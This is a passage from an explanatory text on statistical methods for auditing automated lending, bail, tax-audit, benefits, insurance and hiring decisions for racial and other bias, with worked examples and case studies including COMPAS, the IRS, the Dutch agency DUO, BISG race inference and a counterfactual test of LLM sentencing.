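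This argument depends on people knowing roughly how likely they are to be searched and adjusting their behavior accordingly. It is hard to apply to a loan applicant who has never seen the lender's score.

Auditors can run a better version of the test on software, because the log often contains both the score and the cut-off. If a lender approves everyone above 600, an auditor can compare default rates among borrowers who scored between 600 and 610. If Group B borrowers in that band default less often than the others, the lender is requiring them to be lower-risk to get a loan, even though the cut-off is the same for everyone.

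A lender can still discriminate when default rates at the cut-off are equal. Suppose it uses bank records to assess Group A but assigns every Group B applicant the average risk for their postcode. It could produce scores that are accurate on average for both groups and pass the test, yet refuse many reliable Group B applicants whose bank records would have got them a loan.

### When only some outcomes are visible

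A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where the decision determines whose outcomes are observed. It also affects bail, because a defendant in jail has little opportunity to miss court or commit a crime outside.

Suppose judges release 80 of 100 defendants in Group A and 70 of 100 in Group B, and 20% of those released in each group (16 people in Group A and 14 in Group B) miss court or get arrested again. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. If everyone had been released, the total who would have missed court or been arrested again could be anywhere from 16 to 36 in Group A and from 14 to 44 in Group B. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the lower release rate for Group B reflects higher risk.

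Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, dealt with this problem in New York City by comparing judges. Courts there assign bail judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The more defendants a judge releases, the closer the misconduct rate among them gets to the rate for all defendants. If it is 16% in Group A when judges release 60% of defendants and 20% when they release 80%, extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 24% for the whole group. Suppose the same calculation gives 28% for Group B. The auditor can then fill in the missing figures:

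| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would misbehave if released | 24 | 28 |
| Released among these | 16 (67%) | 14 (50%) |
| Would not misbehave | 76 | 72 |
| Released among these | 64 (84%) | 56 (78%) |

The raw gap in release rates is ten percentage points. It is about 17 points among people who would misbehave and six among those who wouldn't, or about nine on average. The difference in risk therefore explains only about one of the ten points.

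In New York, about two-thirds of the gap between White and Black defendants remained after this adjustment. The method counts such a disparity whether it comes from prejudice, generalisations about race or proxies. In a related paper, the same three economists tested a machine-learning model trained without race. The model recommended release for White defendants eight percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

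The estimates depend on how the researchers extend the line, though this matters less if some judges release almost everybody. They also depend on the court's records of misconduct. An automated system has no panel of judges, so an auditor has to find variation in leniency elsewhere. For instance, if an agency randomly assigns claims to caseworkers who can override the software, the auditor could use lenient caseworkers in the same way that the researchers used lenient judges.

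### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about errors in risk scores concerns COMPAS. *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, compared defendants' scores in Broward County with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had medium or high scores. Among those who did, 48% of White defendants and 28% of Black defendants had low scores. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

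Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the scores meant much the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's own figures partly support this, since 63% of Black defendants with medium or high scores reoffended, compared with 59% of White defendants.

Both sides could be right about the numbers because of an identity given in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the COMPAS study described in the first section:

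false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend, v is the share of high scorers who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders who had high scores. The false alarm rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but had high scores. Suppose v and c are both 60% in each of two groups, but p is 50% in one and 40% in the other. The false alarm rates are then 40% and 27%. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't have the same v, c and false alarm rate in both.

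The choice between them is partly moral. A person who would never have reoffended has reason to care about the false alarm rate, while a judge who needs to know what a high score means will care more about v. Models other than COMPAS show the same pattern. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) trained four models on National Institute of Justice data. The models were biased against Black people by several measures, but by others they were either unbiased or biased against White people.

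Both sides also used arrest records to determine who had reoffended. Suppose 40 of 100 people in each group commit another crime, and police arrest 20 of the 40 in Group A and 30 of the 40 in Group B. A tool that flagged exactly the 40 reoffenders in each group would look biased against Group A, because it would appear to have wrongly flagged 25% of the Group A people with no new arrest (20 of 80) and 14% of those in Group B (10 of 70). A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would have no recorded errors, but it would flag 30 people in Group B and only 20 in Group A, although the same number of people reoffended in each group.

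### Tax audits and a random sample

Tax law determines what each person owes, and an examiner with enough time can usually work out the amount. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) relied on this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, a study of how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, chooses whom to audit.

The study used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for ordinary audits. Those audits provide no information about people the IRS didn't select. But the IRS also audits a random sample of returns each year for research, checking almost every line, and the study pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010–2014. The IRS doesn't record race. The study estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, so its main results are ranges.

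The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. About a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that attracts many audits. About 70% came from differences among EITC claimants, where the IRS audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others.

Elzayn and colleagues then checked whether Black claimants had simply underpaid by more. For any group and any level of underpayment:

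audit rate at that level = share of the group's audits at that level × group's audit rate ÷ share of the whole group at that level

Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group and finds an underpayment of about $4,000 in 20% of those audits, while 10% of the whole group underpaid by that much. The IRS then audits 6% of the people who underpaid by about $4,000 (20% × 3% ÷ 10%). The 10% figure can come only from the random audits. At every level of underpayment, Black claimants were more likely to be audited than other claimants.

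The team also used the random audits to test other selection rules. They treated the randomly audited claimants as the whole population, ranked their returns by each rule, and selected from the top until they reached the actual audit rate of 1.45%. Two of the rules used the true audit results, which no tax authority could know beforehand, and two used a model's predictions.

| Rule for selecting EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
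|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, known perfectly | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underpayment, known perfectly | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underpayment, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The direction of the gap depends on what the IRS is looking for. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, and this mistake was more common among Black claimants. Elzayn and colleagues suggest this is partly because fewer Black parents are married, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. The largest total underpayments mostly come from hidden business income, and the people who hid the most were disproportionately not Black. Because credits are capped and hidden income is not, selecting by total underpayment also found more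 money. With perfect knowledge, it found an average of $22,578 per return, compared with $9,595 when selecting by overclaimed credits.

The IRS keeps its rule secret, but official documents describe its main program for these audits as a search for ineligible credit claims. The simulated version of that rule produced a similar racial gap. An auditor who modelled flags from the IRS program's inputs would probably have accepted its focus on credits as normal practice, but the random audits showed how much that focus mattered.

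They also showed that the choice explained only part of the gap. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed credits, the gap would have been 1.08 percentage points instead of 1.96. Prediction errors may explain some of the rest. The IRS checks children's birth records to see who can claim them, and the father's details were missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

The choice between pursuing overclaimed credits and pursuing total underpayment is a policy question that the random audits can inform but not settle. Audits of EITC returns with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 each, against $23 for other EITC returns, so it might have to do fewer audits. Elzayn and colleagues found that the extra underpayment detected would far exceed the extra cost.

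### How the IRS responded

IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the Senate in May 2023 that the agency's initial findings supported the existence of a disparity, and that it did not use race to select cases. By September, the agency's own research had confirmed the study's general findings (IRS, 2023). The IRS promised far fewer audits of certain credits, changed how its risk scores used information on where children live, and announced trials of two new ways of selecting cases.

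*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the main division responsible started 53% fewer EITC audits that year (86,521, compared with 183,607 the year before), but that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. Fewer audits don't necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS halved the audit rates of 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for other claimants, the gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be almost three times as likely to be audited.

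IRS officials told TIGTA that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk, whatever their demographics. TIGTA found it unclear how the agency would measure noncompliance by race among everyone who claims the credit. The random audits would be an obvious place to start.

Results from ordinary audits are less suitable, partly because the IRS chose whom to audit and partly because of how it recorded errors. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the IRS's main measure of success counted an audit as having found an error if the taxpayer didn't reply. IRS officials said that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Suppose the IRS audits 100 people in each group. It proves errors by 50 people in Group A and 40 in Group B, and gets no reply from 10 in Group A and 30 in Group B. The recorded success rates are 60%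 and 70%. An outcome test on those figures would suggest that the IRS was too lenient with Group B, and a model trained on them could learn to select people who don't reply.

### Dutch student grants and two small samples

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a simple points formula to identify which of them might be cheating, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025). The formula gave higher risk scores to students who were young, in vocational education or living near their parents. DUO staff then selected students for home visits.

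DUO also checked a very small number of students at random. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024), a report by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, describes random samples of 387 students from 2014 and 293 from 2017. Checks found misuse in 3.6% and 3.8% of these cases. The full selection process, which used risk scores and staff choices, had success rates of 38.9% in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019.

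Those figures make the process look about ten times as good as chance, but they don't show that each part of it was justified. When Algorithm Audit tested the criteria on the random samples, some distances from the parental home predicted misuse, but age did not. Type of education predicted it in 2014 but not in 2017, and the Dutch government later told parliament that it had not been a justified criterion (Tweede Kamer, 2024). A profile can do better than chance because of one good criterion while the others only add to the burden on particular groups.

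According to the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a set of memos to the minister, the formula in 2014 rated students with a non-European migration background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff made the disparity worse, because among students rated high-risk they were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. The ministry found no new evidence of prejudice by individual officials, and noted that work instructions, such as one excluding student houses from visits, could have contributed. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the consultancy PwC had also found that staff carried out more checks in areas with many immigrants.

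Because DUO checked these students more, it also found more misuse among them, which the ministry called a magnifying-glass effect. The random samples could have shown whether these students misused the grant more often, but the samples were too small, with only about 25 cases of misuse in total. DUO would have needed about 750 random checks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misuse rates of 3% and 6%.

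Court and appeal decisions could not establish the correct decision for every student. Students won one in four court cases, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, which suggests that many of DUO's findings were wrong. But rulings existed only for students who had challenged an accusation by DUO. The Dutch Ministry of Education found that DUO upheld internal objections equally often whatever the student's origin, and took this as a sign that the objection stage was unbiased. That inference has the same weakness as an outcome test, because the strength of the cases could have differed between groups.

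In June 2023 the education minister told DUO to check students only by random sample until further notice, according to a reply published by the Tweede Kamer (2023). The government later apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

### Deciding a few cases at random

The selection systems at the IRS and DUO never received race or migration background as an input. Random audits made up only about 2% of the IRS's audits for tax year 2014, but there were enough of them for outsiders to compare its selections with what people really owed. Other organisations that use automated decisions should consider setting aside a small random share of cases and deciding them independently of the system.

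How to audit depends on the decision. For a benefit with precise rules, an experienced caseworker can decide the claim without seeing the software's answer. A lender can approve a few applicants whom its software would refuse and see who repays. If it approves 200 of them, 30% default and each default costs $2,000, the experiment costs $120,000, minus any profit from the other loans. Releasing defendants at random would be much harder to defend, so for bail it makes more sense to use the random assignment of judges. For sentencing, a second judge could decide a case independently, but this would show only how much judges disagree, because there is no correct number of months.

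The sample should be larger where errors matter most. Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year and refuses 20,000. The refusals are split evenly between two groups, and about 10% of them are wrong. If the agency rechecks 1,500 claims drawn at random from all 100,000, only about 300 will be refusals, and the difference between the groups' wrongful refusal rates will have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If all 1,500 are refusals, the margin falls to about three points. The agency would need a separate sample of approvals to find people it had wrongly paid. It should also record each case's chance of selection so that an auditor can weight the results.

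Random cases can be useful even when there are too few to support an estimate on their own. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of IRS audit selection, found that even a 10% random sample could reduce the bias in estimates about the whole population by a factor of more than 2.5.

The main objection to random checks is that they bother people who have done nothing wrong. DUO found no misuse in about 96% of the cases it sampled at random, and a line-by-line tax audit is a serious burden. Agencies can limit this burden by keeping the sample small and checking records they already hold before contacting anyone. Targeted checks also bother innocent people, and they spread the burden less evenly. In 2014, students with a non-European background were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a home visit that found no misuse.

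## Auditing when race is not recorded

A random sample can show how often a system wrongly refuses people, but an auditor who wants to compare racial groups also needs to know each person's race. Federal sentencing files record each defendant's race, sex and district, but most organisations that use automated decisions do not record race, so an auditor cannot fit either the second-stage model or a joint regression.

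Sometimes race is not recorded because the law restricts asking for it. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that US mortgage lenders report applicants' race, but credit card and car loan companies generally may not ask for it, even though they have to show that they don't discriminate by race.

### Asking people, or linking to official records

The simplest solution is to ask people their race, make answering voluntary, and promise that the answer won't affect the decision. US rules allow lenders to do this for compliance checks. But many people don't answer. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits of hiring tools and found that 83% reported missing race or sex for some applicants. In several audits, this information was missing for most applicants.

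A survey sent after the decision can be worse. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in Group A and 40 of 100 in Group B, and everyone replies except half of the refused Group B applicants. The approval rate among Group B's respondents is then 40 out of 70, or 57%, so the apparent gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to three. Asking about race at the time of application is safer.

Some governments already hold the information. A national statistics office can match an agency's cases to its own records and return only totals for each group, so the agency never learns any individual's origin. The Dutch figures on student grants and migration background came from such a match. But an auditor can't fit a regression to a few totals, so the statistics office has to run the analysis or supply totals for many narrow categories of case. Private companies in the US ordinarily can't get this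 kind of match, because the Census Bureau has to keep individual answers confidential.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

US auditors therefore often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a person's surname, then adjusts for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(race | area) ÷ P(race)

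The last term is the group's share of the national population. Dividing by it means an area shifts the estimate only if its make-up differs from the country's.

The example below uses a woman who lives in census tract 020100 in Autauga County, Alabama. Chen and colleagues give the tract's racial shares from the 2010 census. The surname and first-name figures are invented, and the national shares are rough.

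| | People with her surname | Her tract | Country | Surname × tract ÷ country | BISG estimate | With first name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 10% | 12% | 0.433 | 43% | 75% |
| White | 45% | 86% | 67% | 0.578 | 57% | 25% |
| Hispanic | 2% | 2% | 15% | 0.003 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1% | 1% | 6% | 0.002 | under 1% | under 1% |

The products add up to about 1.015, and dividing each by that total gives the BISG estimate. Based on her surname alone, she was slightly more likely to be Black, but adding her address makes White more likely.

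The last column uses BIFSG, an extended version that includes first names. Suppose four in 10,000 Black people have her first name, compared with one in 10,000 people in each other group. Multiplying the product for Black people by four and dividing by the new total raises the chance that she is Black to 75%.

The calculation assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. Vietnamese surnames, for example, are more common in some Asian neighbourhoods than in others. Even with perfect data, many people would have an estimate near 50%. *Protecting consumers* (2024), an article by the actuarial firm Milliman, describes BIFSG as fairly accurate but notes that names and locations can't reliably identify everybody's race, even in theory.

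### How the errors distort a gap

An auditor can use these probabilities to give each person a single label, usually the most likely group, and leave out anyone whose highest probability is below some threshold. Alternatively, the auditor can count each person partly in each group, so that the woman above would count as 0.75 of a Black applicant and 0.25 of a White one.

Chen and colleagues use an imaginary town with two neighbourhoods to show how labels can mislead. The richer neighbourhood has 70 people from Group A and 30 from Group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. The auditor knows only where people live. The first two rows below are their examples, with the gap from weights added here. The other two rows change only the approval rates.

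| Approval in richer area (A, B) | Approval in poorer area (A, B) | True gap | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |
| 70%, 50% | 70%, 50% | 20 points | 8 points | 3 points |

In the first row, labels misclassify the 30 successful Group B applicants in the richer area as Group A, and the 30 unsuccessful Group A applicants in the poorer area as Group B. Weights avoid this mistake. Chen and colleagues proved that, with enough data and accurate probabilities, the weighted estimate is correct if people with the same name and address do equally well on average whatever their group. The estimate is too low if Group A does better than its Group B neighbours, as in the third row, and too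 high if Group A does worse, as in the second.

The last row is the most worrying for an audit of reliance, because there the lender uses group membership directly and both methods miss most of the effect. Weighting recovers the effect only to the extent that the auditor's information predicts group membership. The correlation between group and neighbourhood here is 0.4, so the weighted gap is 0.4² × 20, or about three points. Adding names would help by improving the predictions.

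Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011–2012, in which applicants had stated their race. They inferred race from the census tract alone. Labels overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weights understated them. The overstatement arose mainly because the labels could identify Black and Hispanic applicants only in tracts where their own group predominated, and their approval rates were lower there than elsewhere. Raising the threshold for assigning a label from 50% to 90% made the overstatement larger and left 63% of applicants without a label, up from 6.5%.

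In the mortgage data, the true gap lay between the two estimates, but the second and fourth rows of the table show that both can be wrong in the same direction. Regulators relied on BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car lender, which was controversial partly because other research had found that the method exaggerates disparities. The tax-audit study reported ranges for this reason.

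Later work has tried to correct the errors. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, which estimates what share of a set of people belongs to a group without trying to get each person right. In its simplest form, the auditor needs to know how often the labels are wrong. In the town above, they put 70% of Group B and 30% of Group A into Group B. In the last row of the table, 46.7% of approved people have a Group B label, so the corrected share is:

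(46.7 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30) = 41.7%

This is right and restores the full 20-point gap. But the same correction applied to the first row puts Group B's share of approvals at −75%, because the labels' error rates differ between approved and refused people. An auditor can check for this difference by asking small random samples of approved and refused people about their race.

### When the address is also a suspected proxy

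Suppose one lender charges everybody in a mostly Group B area more, and another charges Group B members more wherever they live. An auditor with recorded race can tell these lenders apart by comparing neighbours from different groups. If the auditor infers race from addresses alone, all neighbours have the same inferred race, so the auditor can't make this comparison. Using names as well makes inferred race vary somewhat within each area, but the comparison then depends entirely on how well names separate the groups, and many Black and White Americans share surnames.

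The overall gap is easier to estimate. In the earlier postcode example, the groups' average scores differ by 12 points. Labelling people by postcode would give a gap of 20, but weighting gives the correct 12 because the score depends only on the postcode. Weighting also gives the correct gap for more complicated software that doesn't receive race, provided the auditor's estimate of race uses every input the software uses. BISG uses only surname and location, so an auditor would need other data that contain both race and the remaining inputs.

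### Colorado's proposed test for insurers

The closest legal counterpart to the two-stage audit is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), which prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and locations, in ways that unfairly discriminate. Using such data is unfairly discriminatory when the data correlate with race or another protected trait and their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome that goes beyond what insurance losses and costs reasonably justify. The law does not require insurers to collect anyone's race.

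Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would make life insurers that use such data infer race with BIFSG and then run two kinds of test. The first looks for an overall racial gap, using a single regression that includes inferred race. It may control for only five factors: policy type, the amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use. The insurer has to continue to the second test if either of these gaps is statistically significant at the 5% level and large enough:

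- Approval rates for Black, Hispanic, or Asian and Pacific Islander applicants differ from those for White applicants by at least five percentage points.
- One of these groups pays at least 5% more than the average premium per $1,000 of cover. If the average is $2.00, the threshold is $2.10, which makes a $500,000 policy cost $1,050 a year instead of $1,000.

In the second test, the insurer looks for the variables responsible. It fits one regression with all its variables and another that also includes inferred race. If the coefficient of any external variable differs between the two, that variable counts as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer must fix the problem.

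A single regression avoids the shortfall in the two-stage method, but requiring statistical significance lets small insurers pass because they have too little data. With 400 White applicants and 50 Black ones, approval rates of 85% and 75% would not differ significantly, so testing would stop. Huang and Hooker's rule would return "insufficient information" here. The first test also leaves out health, so a gap could partly reflect differences in medical history that insurers may lawfully consider.

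The second test has a more basic flaw. The draft takes a comparison that Pope and Sydnor, and Huang and Hooker, use to look for proxies and applies it to the insurer's own decisions. In the postcode example, the postcode's coefficient is 20 whether or not the regression includes race, so the test does not flag the postcode, even though it caused the whole gap.

The comparison would work better on the outcome the decision is supposed to predict. In the earlier table of default rates, a regression without race shows a default rate six percentage points higher in high-risk postcodes. Adding race reduces that difference to zero if postcode is a pure proxy for race, and leaves it at six points if race adds nothing to the prediction. A life insurer could run the same comparison on deaths among its customers, though it might have to wait many years for enough of them.

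If applied to premiums, the draft's test would mostly detect places where a straight-line formula fits the insurer's model badly. It also sets no minimum size for the change in a coefficient, and in real data almost every coefficient changes slightly when a variable is added. The test could therefore label many variables "discriminatory" while doing little to identify which ones stand in for race.

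Insurers and actuaries had other objections. According to Milliman, the American Academy of Actuaries considered the procedure too prescriptive, and several commenters pointed out that the draft doesn't make clear whether to use BIFSG's probabilities or the most likely category. In the mortgage data, that choice determined whether the estimate was too high or too low. Colorado's discussions have covered only race and ethnicity, because no similar method exists for inferring the law's other protected traits, such as religion or disability.

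The state released the draft in September 2023, and the life insurers' trade association offered its own version in June 2024 (Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025)). Neither has become law. A separate rule on how insurers govern their models has applied to life insurance since November 2023 and to car and health insurance since 15 October 2025 (InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025)). That rule requires insurers to describe their statistical testing in annual reports, but the regulator has waived this requirement until it adopts a testing standard. It reissued the waiver on 10 June 2026 (ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*).

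### New York City's impact ratios

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), in effect since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers must get an independent audit of the software every year and publish a summary. For each sex, race and combination of the two, the audit reports an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

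If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. That just meets the four-fifths rule of thumb, under which US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law does not set a minimum ratio.

Now suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool selected none of them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio about 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated ranges like this for the published audits. In 70% of cases, the ratio could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing information belonged to the group in question. The figure was still 28% under the less extreme assumption that people with missing information resembled the others.

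For tools that give scores, the audit replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. But an employer may interview only the top few percent, where a small difference in average scores has a larger effect on the ratio between the two groups' shares. If scores in two equal-sized groups follow bell curves whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, that ratio is 0.85 at the median but about 0.66 for the top 5%.

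Some published ratios may have little to do with the employer's own applicants. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, and to use test data if they have too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8.

Compliance is also hard to check. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Employers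 judge for themselves whether the law applies to them.

Official checks have been weak. The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

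### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for bias testing, but only for providers (the companies that develop a system) of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or access to essential services. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader exception, Article 4a, which also covers other AI systems and the organisations that use them.

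The exception applies only where using the data is "strictly necessary" to detect or correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The organisation must record why other data would not be adequate, limit re-use, control access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The ban on access by other parties could complicate independent audits, because an outside auditor might have to write the analysis and let the organisation run it.

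Article 4a has applied since the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems, which include checking data for bias, have been postponed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education (originally 2 August 2026), and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (originally 2 August 2027). Testing remains optional for everyone newly covered by the exception. The Act doesn't prescribe a formula, so an auditor in Europe still has to choose which cases to compare.

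### One rule under several tests

Suppose the lender in the postcode example refuses everyone in a high-risk postcode. It then approves 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B. The table applies each test to this rule or to the score it is based on, assuming the auditor knows everyone's group.

| Test | What it holds equal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method, with postcode in the baseline | All legally relevant factors | No gap |
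| Colorado's draft, overall test | Five basic factors | Gap of 60 percentage points |
| Colorado's draft, variable test | Every input | Postcode coefficient unchanged |
| Local Law 144 | Nothing | Impact ratio of 0.25 |

The tests with few controls detect the effect of the postcode because they don't control for it as a legitimate reason for refusal. This also means that their results can't show whether a disparity comes from the postcode or from a legitimate requirement. A hospital's hiring tool that selected every applicant with a nursing licence and no one else would also have an impact ratio of 0.25 if 80% of Group A's applicants and 20% of Group B's had one.

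## Changing the attribute and running the system again

An auditor who can submit new cases to a system can change one attribute in an applicant's file, run both versions and compare the results. With this method, called an input-change test, the auditor does not have to compare different people.

### Why it needs no baseline and no correct answer

The lender's score in the postcode example is 50, plus 20 for a high-risk postcode. If an auditor takes an applicant who scores 70 and changes only the postcode, the score falls to 50. Writing s for the score, a for the attribute and x for everything else in the file:

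effect of the change = s(x, a₁) − s(x, a₀)

Income, debts and the rest of the file (x) are the same in both terms, so they cannot explain the difference. The auditor therefore doesn't need to adjust for them or estimate a baseline. The test also doesn't require ground truth, because even if nobody knows whether 70 or 50 is the better score, a system that ignored postcodes would have given the same score twice.

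The test also needs far fewer cases than a comparison of different people. Suppose an attribute adds two months to a sentence, and sentences for otherwise similar people vary with a standard deviation of 20 months. Comparing different people requires about 1,570 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the two months. If software always adds the two months and gives the same answer to the same file, one pair of runs is enough. If its answers to the same file vary with a standard deviation of three months, the auditor needs about 35 pairs for the same 80% chance.

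Language models can give different answers to the same file, sometimes even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from their choice of words. This random variation tends to cancel out in the average change between the original and altered files, but not in the flip rate, the share of files for which the answer changes. If a model approves an application at random 90% of the time, it will give different answers to two identical copies 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An auditor who reports a flip rate should therefore also run the unaltered files twice and report how often those answers differ. The flip rate is still useful because an average can hide changes in opposite directions.

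Changing an attribute and running the system again does not reveal errors unrelated to that attribute. The benefits system that misread weekly wages would pass a test in which the auditor changed claimants' race, and it would still refuse people who qualified.

### Chinese judgments with one fact altered

*LLMs on Trial* applied the test to criminal sentencing. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese judgments and chose 65 labels, such as the defendant's gender, the victim's religion, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The labels have 161 possible values in total, so one version of each judgment for each value would give 177,100 versions (1,100 × 161).

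Some of these facts can lawfully affect a sentence for some crimes. Occupation matters when an official takes a bribe, so the researchers left out such crimes when testing occupation or education. They also left out defendants under 18 or over 75 when testing the defendant's age, because Chinese law has special rules for them.

The prompt instructed each of 16 models to act as a judge and return only the crime, the verdict, the type of punishment and the number of months. The main regression was:

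log(months + 1) = constant for the judgment + effect of the altered value + noise

The regression gives each judgment its own constant, which economists call a fixed effect. This constant absorbs whatever the versions of that judgment have in common, including the offence and the criminal record, so the regression compares each version only with other versions of the same judgment. Suppose a model sentences three male defendants to 12, 36 and 120 months, and the same defendants to 13, 36 and 126 months when they are described as women. The differences in the logarithm of months plus one are 0.074, 0 and 0.048. They average 0.041, so sentences for women are about 4% longer on average.

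At a temperature of 0, changing a label altered the output in over 15% of judgments on average. The paper does not compare this figure with how often the output changes when the same prompt is repeated, so some of the changes may be noise. The regressions are less vulnerable to this noise, and 14 of the 15 models tested at this temperature had more significant effects than expected by chance. Demographic labels had significant effects more often than other labels did.

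The direction of the effects was less consistent. The paper describes the models as generally more lenient to women, in line with earlier research on human decisions. But its tables show that at least four models gave women significantly longer sentences, with Gemini Flash 1.5 giving them sentences about 11% longer. Phi 4 gave women sentences about 3% shorter. Several models were more lenient to defendants with no savings than to those with a million yuan, by 11% for GLM 4 Flash.

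Models whose sentences were closer to those of the real judges had more significant effects. The researchers suggest that models pick up existing inequities as they learn real sentencing patterns. Another possibility is that the more accurate models' sentences vary less, which makes a bias of the same size easier to detect. Suppose a fact adds 2% to sentences in two models, and the auditor has 1,000 judgments. If the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, the effect is 3.2 standard errors from zero, which is significant. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the effect is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, which is not significant.

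Two other results fit this explanation. Models with more variable output had fewer significant effects, and so did models run at a higher temperature. The researchers say that randomness may mask bias. Ranking the models by the average size of their effects would be fairer. None of the models was accurate, since their sentences differed from the judges' by an average of 65 months.

### Do the significant results add up?

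Of the 161 values, 65 serve as reference values, such as "male" for gender, which leaves 96 comparisons. With a 10% threshold and no real effects, about 9.6 of them should look significant. *LLMs on Trial* calculates the chance of getting at least k significant results out of N comparisons at threshold τ:

P(k or more) = sum over j from k to N of C(N, j) × τʲ × (1 − τ)ᴺ⁻ʲ

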